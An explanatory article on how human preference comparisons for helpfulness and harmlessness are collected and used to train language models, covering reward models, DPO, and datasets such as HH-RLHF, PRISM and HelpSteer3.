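# What Distinguishes Preferred from Rejected Responses in Human Preference Data for Helpfulness and Harmlessness

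## What a preference pair is and how it trains a model

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers then train it further to make it an assistant, and much of that training relies on people comparing its answers. A person reads a prompt (the user's message and any conversation before it) and two responses, then marks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the mark make up a preference pair. Developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these pairs, and the practice is still current. Anthropic's system card for its 2026 models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs that outside workers do to improve its models. People could instead write ideal answers for the model to copy, but Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on this kind of training, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far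 easier than writing a good one.

Which of two responses people prefer depends on whether they are judging helpfulness or harmlessness, so the same refusal can be rejected in one pair and preferred in another. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. One response advises blotting the stain, rinsing it in cold water and using a detergent made for wool. The other reads, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Almost anyone asked which response helps more will pick the washing advice. Now suppose a user asks how to read a neighbour's email without the neighbour noticing. One response suggests guessing the answers to the security questions from the neighbour's social media posts, and the other is the same refusal. The refusal is the preferred response if the question is which one does less harm.

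The annotator is the person who compares the responses, and may be a paid crowdworker, an expert or an ordinary user voting on a website. The response recorded as better is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response. The jumper pair is a helpfulness comparison and the email pair is a harmlessness comparison. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers the two questions separately. Their public dataset, HH-RLHF, keeps the answers separate, so it is useful for studying what people reward under each question.

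### From choices to scores

Individual choices are awkward to train on, so developers usually use a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score. (Bai and colleagues call theirs a preference model.) Developers often build one by taking a language model and adding a final layer that produces the score (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

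The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from statistics. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

P(annotator picks A) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If the washing advice scores 3 and the refusal scores 2, the lead is 1. The reward model then predicts that the annotator picks the advice with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 1 / 1.37 ≈ 0.73, or 73%.

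Training then compares that prediction with what the annotator did. The penalty, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice. If the annotator picked the advice, the loss is −ln(0.73), or 0.31. If the reward model had the same lead the wrong way round, with the refusal ahead by 1, it gave the actual choice only a 27% chance, and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to bring the average loss down, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the model has in the wrong order:

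| Lead of the chosen response | Predicted chance of the actual choice | Loss | Strength of the push to widen the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |

The last column is one minus the predicted chance, which is what calculus gives for the slope of the loss.

A single label doesn't show how much better the preferred response was. The size of a lead comes from many similar pairs. If annotators pick one kind of response over another in 73 of 100 comparable cases, the loss is lowest when the lead is 1. Elo ratings in chess use the same curve on a different scale, and Bai and colleagues convert a lead of 1 into about 174 Elo points.

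The predicted choice between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. Rafailov and colleagues note that adding the same amount to the scores of all the responses to a prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. A score of 2 for the refusal in the jumper pair therefore cannot be compared with a score of 2 for the refusal in the email pair.

The formula also assumes that each response to a prompt has one score that holds for everybody. If half of the annotators strongly prefer one kind of answer and the other half strongly prefer its opposite, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is zero, the same as if none of the annotators had a preference.

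To test whether the curve fits real choices, Bai and colleagues took pairs kept out of training, sorted them by the difference between the two responses' scores, and counted how often the annotator had picked the higher-scoring one. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, the counts followed the curve very closely. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was slightly under-confident, meaning that annotators picked the higher-scoring response a little more often than predicted. The fit was worse among high-scoring responses, which is unfortunate because training a language model on the scores pushes it toward those responses. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other kind.

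### From scores to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model in place of the annotator. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the approach to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Developers usually start by training the language model to imitate good example answers. They then sample pairs of responses from it, have annotators compare them, and fit a reward model to the annotators' choices. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

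There is a brake on this last step. The quantity that training maximises is the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

average score − β × drift

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets how heavily it is penalized. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, the language model will learn to produce odd text that scores well but that no annotator would like. Practice varies, though, and Bai and colleagues, who set their penalty weight at 0.001, suspected that they could have done without it.

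Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the shortcut that Rafailov and colleagues proposed. It drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and it rests on a neat piece of algebra. The RLHF objective above has a known best solution: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(score/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Turning this around gives the score in terms of the probabilities:

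score = β × ln(new probability / starting probability) + a constant for the prompt

The constant is a sum over every possible response, so it can't be computed in practice. But Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Developers can therefore use the language model's own probabilities for the scores and train it directly on the pairs with the same loss as before.

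If β is 0.1, a lead of 1 requires the chosen response to become about 22,000 times more likely relative to the rejected one than it was at the start. For a chosen response of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), making each token about 5% more likely is enough, even if the rejected response's probability does not change.

Each DPO step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

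### "Chosen" means better than the other one

Both methods learn from a contrast between responses, so a "chosen" response is better than the rejected one but not necessarily good. Suppose a user asks when the Berlin Wall fell, and one response says 1988 while the other says 1968. Both are wrong, but a sensible annotator picks 1988, which enters the dataset as the chosen response. Lambert makes the same point about preference data in general, that the chosen answer is better than the alternatives shown, but sometimes every alternative is wrong. Harmlessness comparisons are especially prone to this problem. In HH-RLHF, annotators marked the more harmful response, so the "chosen" one is simply the other response, which may be bad advice that is only vaguer.

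Training on such pairs often does not lower a model to the level of the chosen responses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows why with an experiment that treated more bold section headings as better. A small Llama model wrote 5.9 headings per answer on average. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered its average to 4.4, but using DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two raised the average to 81.1. The model had learned to make nearly every word a heading, although no response in the training data had more than three.

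The controls show that the model learned the direction of the difference between the paired responses. Reversing the pairs, so that two headings were preferred over three, lowered the average to 1.1. When both responses had three headings, the average stayed at 6.1, almost where it began. The model continued in the preferred direction far past anything an annotator had seen.

The effect also appears, though less dramatically, when the responses in a pair differ in overall quality rather than in headings. Geng and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on pairs of responses written by weaker models. Training it to imitate the chosen responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5. They also found that chosen responses stop being useful when they are much worse than the model's own. Otherwise,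 the size of the quality gap within the pair mattered most.

Reading only the chosen responses is a poor way to find out what a dataset teaches. A model trained on HH-RLHF may learn to do something that hardly any chosen response does, if the chosen responses tend slightly more in that direction than the rejected ones.

### Prompts, responses and choices

Where do the differences within pairs come from? Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, write the making of a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities:

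P(prompt) × P(two responses, given the prompt) × P(choice, given the prompt and the responses)

Someone, often the annotator, writes a prompt, language models usually supply two responses, and a person chooses between them. Changing any one of the prompts, the responses or the question annotators answer can change what a model learns from the dataset. If every prompt is about laundry, the pairs contain nothing about reading other people's email. If both responses always give sound washing advice, the pairs contain nothing about refusals, however much annotators dislike them. If annotators are asked to judge harm instead of helpfulness, the preferred response can become the rejected one.

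Movva and colleagues use this split to distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A measurable preference is a feature that differs between the two responses in a dataset's pairs, so annotators' choices could reveal a preference about it. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which response annotators chose. A model can learn such a feature whether or not it caused the choice.

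A feature can be measurable even when annotators, on average, express little preference about it. In Community Alignment, a dataset that Meta researchers collected in five countries, some responses hedged by making their answer depend on the user's circumstances, while others gave a definite recommendation. Movva and colleagues found that hedging changed a response's chance of winning by about one percentage point.

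Preference pairs can't show that people want a kind of response that neither option offers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that speaks to their faith, and others would like a secular one. If both responses in every such pair are secular, adding more annotators won't reveal who wants which. Someone who wanted a religious reply still has to pick one of the two secular ones, and the dataset records that choice as a preference about something else, perhaps warmth or length.

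This happens often. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from 21 language models on everyday prompts. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a response that leaned toward traditional or religious values, and 30% contained one that stressed economic and physical security. Yet when they surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, a substantial share in each country preferred such responses.

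They also tested how the gap affects training. To remove human disagreement, they had an AI judge make every choice, always favouring one given value. With responses sampled in the usual way, the fine-tuned models barely shifted toward that value. The same judge preferred their answers to the original model's at rates close to chance. When the researchers instead asked a single model to write four responses reflecting diverse values, the win rates rose to around 70–90%. Drawing the responses from 21 different models helped much less.

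The way developers generate responses therefore determines much of what a preference dataset can show. Movva and colleagues compared Community Alignment, whose responses came from that kind of request for diverse values, with PRISM, an earlier dataset that sampled independently from 21 models. Both projects told annotators to start conversations about values. In PRISM the responses differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the topic, while in Community Alignment they differed in what they recommended. PRISM can show how people react when a model declines to discuss abortion, but Community Alignment is better suited to showing which of several substantive answers they prefer.

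## Collecting comparisons for helpfulness and for harmlessness

The comparisons in HH-RLHF come from conversations between crowdworkers and Anthropic's models. At each turn, the worker wrote a message, read two responses, picked one and continued the conversation from it. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Several later projects used modified versions of this setup.

### The crowdworkers

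Bai and colleagues recruited most of the workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They invited only US-based workers with the site's "Masters" qualification, because spot checks suggested that a broader, international pool gave considerably worse data. About 20 workers supplied about 80% of the comparisons. The researchers read these workers' conversations and kept working with those whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied. They also hired freelancers by the hour on Upwork after a similarly light check. This gave them around 30 "select" workers, whom they messaged every day on Slack.

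None of these people had to show good judgement about responses. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who write well and hold interesting conversations are also better judges, and writing was easy to check. Researchers usually test judgement by giving every worker the same examples and scoring how often each worker agrees with the researchers' own labels, but that is hard when every worker is having a different conversation. Bai and colleagues also tried having workers review one another's choices, but workers who raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores because the two responses were harder to tell apart.

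What evidence there is doesn't favour the guess. The researchers compared how well people did as reviewers with how well they wrote, and found a poor match, although the reviewing scores were noisy too. (Their own choices agreed with the workers' only about 63% of the time.)

A second, larger group from Mechanical Turk worked less regularly and mostly did red-teaming, deliberately trying to get a model to produce harmful output. Of the 115 people in this group who answered a survey, 82% were white and none were under 25. Of the 28 select workers who answered, 68% were white and none were over 54. The two halves of HH-RLHF therefore come partly from different people, so differences between the halves may reflect the workers as well as the question they were asked.

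### Two interfaces

Anthropic mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" mean, but it gave the helpfulness workers a fair amount of guidance. It told them to ask for help with any task that a model can do in text, and to pick the more helpful and honest response. Help meant the kind that a friend or an expert would give. In one of the instructions' worked examples, a user asks what flights from Dallas to Atlanta cost. Giving an exact fare of $317 counts as a terrible response, because the model couldn't look up fares. Saying that it can't search the internet and so can't help is a good response. A better one admits the same limit and then offers a rough figure of a few hundred dollars.

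Under these instructions, workers should prefer an honest refusal to a confidently made-up answer, even when comparing responses for helpfulness. Workers also read that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. Judging helpfulness therefore included judging honesty and, to a small extent, harmlessness. But workers may not always have followed the instructions. Bai and colleagues report that workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work.

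The red-teaming interface looked almost the same. Anthropic asked workers to make the model behave badly, by getting it to use toxic language or help with a harmful goal such as a bank robbery, and then to pick the more harmful of two responses. It did not define harm. It later suggested that the select workers could pretend the model had given them advice on robbing a bank the day before and ask for more, or ask a question with a false premise, such as why it is important to add machine screws when cooking pasta. It also told them they could count a confident factual error as harm. The "more harmful" response in this half of the data may therefore be one that helps with a crime or one that gets a fact wrong.

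Anthropic asked workers to pick the worse response because it was also studying how people can attack its models, and this question let a worker push a successful attack further. Early versions had asked for the least harmful response instead, which sometimes confused workers who were trying to provoke harm and led them to make errors.

The public dataset reverses these choices in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, so the response labeled "chosen" is the one the worker did not select. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of the dataset, that the workers judged only harm.

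The conversation continued from the response the worker clicked. In the email pair, the worker clicks the advice about security questions, and the dataset lists that advice as rejected and the refusal as chosen. The worker then asks which of the neighbour's posts to look at first, and the model writes two new responses to a prompt that includes its earlier, rejected advice.

Red-teaming conversations tend to get worse in this way from turn to turn. By the third or fourth turn, refusing means changing course rather than declining from the start. Helpfulness conversations tend to improve because the more helpful response becomes part of the next prompt. Bai and colleagues came to think that this difference had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, partly because the harmlessness data contains so few good responses to harmful requests. They advised other developers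 to let conversations continue from the better response.

### Three rounds of data

Anthropic collected the comparisons in three rounds, with better responses each time:

| Round | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | 22,000 | 0 |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

The base model had 52 billion parameters and no RLHF training. It had learned to respond as if its prompt began with sample dialogues featuring a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The second round used rejection sampling, in which the same kind of model usually wrote 16 candidate responses and a reward model trained on the first round selected the best to show the worker. In the online round, workers talked to models that Anthropic had already trained with RLHF and replaced roughly every week, to collect comparisons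 between better responses. Workers hired through Upwork could edit a response, and Anthropic recorded the edited version as better than the original, so a little of the online data is partly human writing.

About 95% of the harmlessness comparisons come from the base-model round, compared with 37% of the helpfulness comparisons. The two halves of the data differ in their prompts and the quality of their responses, as well as in the question asked.

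According to Lambert, workers compared responses on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint. In the helpfulness task, Anthropic asked them to use the buttons near the middle when two responses were about equally good or bad, and especially when both had serious problems. It then dropped every comparison with the weakest preference and gave the rest equal weight. The dataset therefore can't show how often workers saw no real difference between two responses. It probably also contains fewer pairs of equally bad responses than workers saw.

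### Undefined or written criteria

One reason to leave the criteria open is Bai and colleagues' argument that human feedback is most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to write down. They also hoped that a varied dataset would give as much value for money as a smaller, more intensively checked one.

The red-teaming prompts show the problems this can cause. Chehbouni and colleagues sorted them into ten topics, including theft, drugs, violence and harmful pranks, one of which they had to label "irrelevant". Some workers asked about violent crimes, while another asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. Every comparison counts the same in training, and HH-RLHF has no labels that separate serious harms from trivial ones.

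*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models, with separate written guidelines for helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness meant how well a response fulfilled the request, so detailed instructions for making a bomb could be helpful but unsafe. As at Anthropic, annotators wrote their own prompts, and for safety Meta told them to concentrate on adversarial ones.

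Annotators also labelled each response in the safety data as safe or unsafe. Both responses were safe in 47% of the pairs and both were unsafe in 35%. Only the remaining 18% paired a safe chosen response with an unsafe rejected one. Meta excluded pairs in which the chosen response was unsafe and the rejected one was safe, because it believed that people would also find the safer response better. Excluding them may be sensible for training, but it means that nobody can use the data to test that belief.

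Written criteria make annotators' choices more uniform, but the choices then reflect the guidelines as well as the annotators. This suits a developer who has already decided how a model should behave and wants annotators to apply that decision. Researchers who want to know how people differ have reason to give as little guidance as possible. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) wanted to study disagreement, so in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* they gave participants no guidelines on what makes a response good.

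### Separate questions or one overall choice

HH-RLHF asks about helpfulness and harmlessness separately, but in conversations on different topics. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the helpfulness conversations covered topics such as cooking, history and holidays, while the red-teaming ones covered topics such as digital piracy, relationships and alcohol. The only topic the two halves shared was the interaction between workers and models. If refusals lose in one half and win in the other, the cause could be either the question workers were asked or the prompts.

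Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University, by having annotators judge separately which of two responses was more helpful and which was less harmful. For the email request, an annotator could mark the guessing advice as more helpful and the refusal as less harmful, and the dataset would include both judgments. The 28 full-time annotators, who had some help from AI, also made a single overall choice for each pair.

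Each response also has a safety label, which covers 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Minor harm is short-lived, and the person affected recovers without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and requires professionals or the government to intervene. Severe harm affects whole groups for a long time and takes national or international resources to repair. Chehbouni and colleagues found that HH-RLHF lacks this kind of information.

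PKU-SafeRLHF has a narrower range of prompts, though. Language models wrote at least 78% of them, mostly by producing three versions of a request, from mildly to severely harmful. So "more helpful" in this dataset largely means more helpful with a risky request, and the comparisons tell us little about helpfulness with everyday requests.

If annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately and find one response more helpful and the other less harmful, the developer has to decide which one the model should give. With a single overall choice, the annotator weighs the two, but nobody can tell afterwards why a response won. Ji and colleagues trained three models on each kind of data and got better results from the separate judgments. After training on separate judgments, one model's responses beat those of its untrained version on harmlessness 94% of the time, compared with 89% after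 training on single choices, and it did better on helpfulness too. They also used a different training method for the separate judgments, so the data may not explain all of the improvement.

PKU-SafeRLHF's notation, like HH-RLHF's, is easy to misread. In Ji and colleagues' harmlessness comparisons, the "winner" is the more harmful response. They use these comparisons to train a model that gives higher scores to more harmful responses.

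### Forced choices, ties and degrees of preference

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) did not let annotators declare a tie when comparing responses for a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia. They wanted annotators who saw no difference between two responses to look harder rather than avoid a choice. Annotators could say that one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other, or that neither was valid if the pair was so bad that picking a winner would be pointless.

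The same annotators had already rated every response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, but the comparisons captured differences that these ratings missed. When two responses had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

Its successor, HelpSteer3, has the same options. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected three to five independent judgements for each of about 40,000 pairs. They scored each judgement from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), kept the three that agreed most and averaged them. Averaging reintroduces ties. If two annotators slightly prefer the first response and one slightly prefers the second, the average of −1, −1 and 1 is about −0.3, which rounds to zero. In HelpSteer2, 22% of the samples ended up at zero. The researchers left such pairs out when they trained reward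 models on either dataset, much as Anthropic had left out weak preferences. Meta also seems to have filtered out pairs with similar responses for its later Llama 3 models, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents.

The degrees of preference carry information. Meta's safety reward model agreed with the annotator on 94% of the safety pairs marked "significantly better" but on only 55% of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure", which is close to chance. Using the degrees in training has given mixed results. In the HelpSteer2 work, weighting a "much better" pair three times as heavily as a "slightly better" one raised a reward model's score on a standard test from 91.5 to 92.7. Meta's method, which requires a larger score gap when the preference is stronger, left the score at 91.5.

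The strength of the preferences recorded also varies with the annotators. In HelpSteer3, annotators from one company mostly gave firm judgements, while those from another, who handled the languages other than English, gave ratings clustered around "slightly better". The training each company gives its annotators may explain the difference, but so may easier prompts.

PRISM goes furthest in this direction. Participants placed each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and Kirk and colleagues recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 that participants never saw. Researchers can turn ratings into rankings but not rankings into ratings, and a slider shows how strongly someone feels. But using a slider is more work for participants, which adds noise, and two people who like a response equally may give it different scores.

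### Where the responses come from

Nearly all the responses in HH-RLHF come from Anthropic's own 52-billion-parameter models. Lambert explains that comparisons are most useful for training when they involve the model being trained or a closely related one, because models write differently and the reward model will have to score responses from the model being trained. For the same reason, Meta had its annotators compare responses from two variants of the current Llama 2 chat model, and it collected new batches every week to keep the reward model up to date with the chat model.

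A dataset meant for many developers has no single model to match. In HelpSteer3, two different models out of a pool of 17 answered each prompt. PRISM drew on 21 models. Up to four of them answered a participant's first message, and from the second turn on, the participant rated two responses from whichever model had received the highest rating. PRISM has 8,011 conversations and 27,172 turns, so about 70% of its turns compare two responses from the same model. These responses were more alike than those in the first turn, and participants' ratings of them were closer together.

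Community Alignment instead gets varied responses by asking a model for them. For the opening turn, Zhang and colleagues had one model write three responses reflecting diverse values, then added an ordinary response from a Llama model. Annotators picked one of the four.

The features that Movva and colleagues found illustrate how responses differ in manner in PRISM and in substance in Community Alignment. In 20% of PRISM's data, the responses differed in whether they refused to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic, and in 23% they differed in whether they gave a definite opinion instead of staying neutral. In Community Alignment, the differences included whether responses emphasized sustainability (13%), made suggestions off the beaten path (13%) or gave practical steps instead of advice about mindset (15%).

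Movva and colleagues attribute this to how the projects generated their responses, which is likely but hard to prove from the two datasets alone. Two-thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment are in languages other than English, while almost all of PRISM's are in English. Kirk and colleagues also told their models to stay within 50 words to keep length from affecting the ratings, which leaves little room for substance.

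Zhang and colleagues' training experiment is better evidence because it used PRISM's prompts throughout and changed only the responses, and this changed what the models learned. On everyday prompts, asking for diverse values quadrupled the share of four-response sets with at least one traditional or religious response, to 60%. It also raised the share with at least one response that stressed economic and physical security, to 53%. Making a model's word choices more random did not reliably widen the range of values.

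A model asked for varied responses may produce ones unlike anything it would normally write, whereas Anthropic and Meta needed their reward models to score normal responses. Drawing responses from one model suits a developer who is improving that model, but a study of what people want benefits from deliberate variety.

### Paid annotators or ordinary users

All the annotators described so far were paid. Paying people lets researchers choose them, train them and find out who they are. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 participants born in 75 countries, paid them £9 an hour and linked every rating to the participant's profile. The 3,603 annotators behind Community Alignment came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For 2,582 of its prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so researchers can see directly where annotators disagree, whereas HH-RLHF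 and PRISM have only one annotator per prompt.

Paying annotators also makes it possible to recruit experts. HelpSteer3 had more than 6,400 annotators, who needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and experience as software engineers to judge code. They could search the internet to check facts but could not use a language model.

Ordinary users cost less and supply their own questions, but relying on them also creates problems. Lambert describes how ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two responses and asked which is better. The best-known public source of such choices is LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models and vote for one or declare a tie. Visitors ask whatever they like and judge the responses without guidelines, so the votes reflect what they enjoy or find useful. Nobody has trained the voters or selected them to represent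 a wider population.

Stanford Human Preferences comes from an even less controlled setting, Reddit, where people write the answers and other readers vote on them. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that it contains 385,000 preferences across 18 subject areas. The voters were not labeling data for a dataset, and most of the answers were not written with a chatbot in mind. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes help a response win on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. The voters may have different tastes from paid workers, or jokes may suit a forum better than a request for help.

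Dataset designers also choose whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the responses. That person knows best what the prompt was for, but may favour a response that agrees with them. Anthropic, Meta, and Kirk and colleagues all had the same person do both. HelpSteer3's prompts come from real users' conversations with chatbots, and separate specialists judged the responses. It also excludes potentially unsafe prompts, so it provides almost no evidence about harmlessness.

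Public datasets give only a partial view of current practice. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with all its human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. Companies that sell access to their models publish even less, which is one reason researchers still use a dataset from 2022.

| Dataset | Question | Form of the choice | Source of the responses | Who chose | Size |
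|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | More helpful and honest, or more harmful, on different prompts | Eight-point scale, reduced to a binary choice; weakest preferences dropped | Anthropic's own models | US crowdworkers | 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons |
| Llama 2 data (not public) | Helpfulness or safety, each with written guidelines | Forced choice with four degrees | Two variants of the model in training | Annotators following Meta's guidelines | 1.4 million comparisons |
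| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness and harmlessness on the same pair, plus an overall choice | Binary choice, with safety labels | Three fine-tuned Llama models | 28 full-time workers, with AI help | 166,800 preferences |
| HelpSteer3 | Overall quality, with written guidelines | Three degrees each way, or "neither valid" | 17 models | More than 6,400 paid annotators, many of them specialists | 40,476 pairs |
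| PRISM | How good each response is, with no guidelines | Slider from 1 to 100 | 21 models, then the highest-rated one | 1,500 paid participants | 27,172 sets of responses |
| Community Alignment | Which response the annotator prefers | One of four | One model asked for diverse values, plus an ordinary response | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries | 233,319 comparisons |
| Arena | Which response the visitor prefers | Vote, with a tie option | Two anonymous models | Visitors to the site | Varies by release |
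| Stanford Human Preferences | None; readers vote as they please | Derived from votes | People on Reddit | Reddit users | 385,000 preferences |

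## Measuring which features go with a choice

A preference dataset records which response an annotator chose but almost never why. A reward model's score doesn't explain the choice either. To find out what annotators reward, researchers label responses with features, such as "refuses" or "uses a numbered list", and check which features are associated with being chosen. They can write the list of features beforehand or have a program extract it from the pairs.

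### Features named in advance

The simplest feature to measure is whether a response contains a given string of characters. A reader commenting on *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a post about a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, counted the pairs in which only one response contained "https://". That response was chosen in 199 pairs and rejected in 940 (83%). This conflicts slightly with the complaint from Bai and colleagues that workers often preferred responses with dead links, although 199 cases may be enough to count as "often".

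Researchers now use language models to identify features such as helpfulness, which a string search can't recognise. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to answer a list of mostly yes-or-no questions about each conversation and its last response, covering all 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF's training set. The model assessed each response without access to the other response in the pair or the annotator's choice.

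| Feature | Chosen | Rejected | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 78.2% | 70.3% | +7.9 |
| Coherent | 87.3% | 79.8% | +7.5 |
| Eloquent | 32.4% | 26.6% | +5.8 |
| Harmless | 94.2% | 89.5% | +4.7 |
| Honest | 96.3% | 93.5% | +2.8 |
| Presents itself as human or conscious | 4.1% | 3.0% | +1.1 |
| Refusal | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0 |
| Contains an insult | 0.4% | 1.1% | −0.7 |
| Discriminatory | 1.3% | 2.4% | −1.1 |

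The differences between preferred and rejected responses are small. GPT-4 Turbo labeled most rejected responses helpful and harmless too. In 73% of the pairs, it gave both responses the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, so those labels can't explain the choice in those pairs.

A small average difference can reflect a fairly strong preference, because only pairs with differing labels contribute to it. The helpfulness labels can differ in at most 27% of pairs. For chosen responses to be labelled helpful 7.9 percentage points more often than rejected ones, the helpful response must have been chosen in at least 65% of the pairs where only one response had that label. If the labels differ in only 20% of pairs, that share is 70%. By the same arithmetic, when only one response refuses, the refusal is chosen about 50% of the time.

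Comparing averages one feature at a time has another weakness, which is that features travel together. A refusal is usually short and seldom looks helpful. If short responses lose, it is hard to tell whether annotators dislike the brevity, the refusal or the lack of help. Regression is the standard way to pull such features apart. It gives every feature a weight and picks all the weights together, so that the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible:

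P(annotator picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)))

Here w₁ is the weight of the first feature, and d₁ is 1 if response A has more of it, −1 if response B does, and 0 if they have the same amount. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a weighted sum of named features in place of the reward model's score.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) fitted this kind of regression to 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF to find out whether annotators reward agreement with the user. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or less assertive. The regression predicted the annotator's choice on 71.3% of held-out pairs, compared with about 72% for Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model. No single feature moved the predicted probability by more than about 6 points,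 so the regression's accuracy came from combining many weak preferences.

Revel and colleagues also ran a regression, but on the scores of an open reward model that had HH-RLHF in its training data, so their weights describe that model and only indirectly the annotators. Holding the other features constant, harmless responses scored 2.09 points higher than harmful ones, helpful responses 1.08 higher than unhelpful ones, and refusals 0.61 higher than responses that complied. In an earlier version of the reward model, which had not been trained on HH-RLHF, harmless responses scored 0.85 points lower than harmful ones, and refusals 0.12 lower than responses that complied.

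Refusing has a positive coefficient in the regression, even though refusals are equally common among chosen and rejected responses. This is probably partly because the regression counts the penalty for a refusal's unhelpfulness under helpfulness. The coefficient of 0.61 applies when helpfulness, harmlessness and the other features are held equal.

These results depend on the labels. When Revel and colleagues repeated the labelling on 1% of the data with two small open models, the new labels largely matched GPT-4 Turbo's for harmlessness and somewhat less for helpfulness. Agreement on eloquence and sentiment was sometimes zero, so the "eloquent" row in the table might look quite different with another labeller. A list of features written in advance also can't reveal a preference that nobody thought to include.

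### Features found in the pairs

Movva and colleagues designed their method to work without such a list. It has three steps and uses annotators' choices only in the last.

The method starts with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An OpenAI model turns each response into 1,536 numbers, and the researchers subtract one response's numbers from the other's to capture how the two differ. Nobody can interpret the resulting 1,536 differences directly, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to rebuild them from only 32 numbers, about four of which are non-zero for a typical pair. Because of this limit, the network does best when each of the 32 numbers represents a difference that recurs across many pairs. In the jumper pair from earlier, one of them might represent giving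 practical instructions instead of declining.

A value is positive if response A has more of the feature and negative if response B does. Standard sparse autoencoders don't allow negative values, and when the researchers tried one, it tended to learn the same difference twice, once for each direction. The limit of four is an average. For a batch of 100 pairs, the network keeps the 400 largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a pair with many differences can use more than four.

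The figure of 32 is a judgment call. Raising it to 128 did not improve predictions of annotators' choices, but on Community Alignment it produced 72 distinct features instead of 24. The number of preferences the method finds in a dataset therefore depends partly on this setting.

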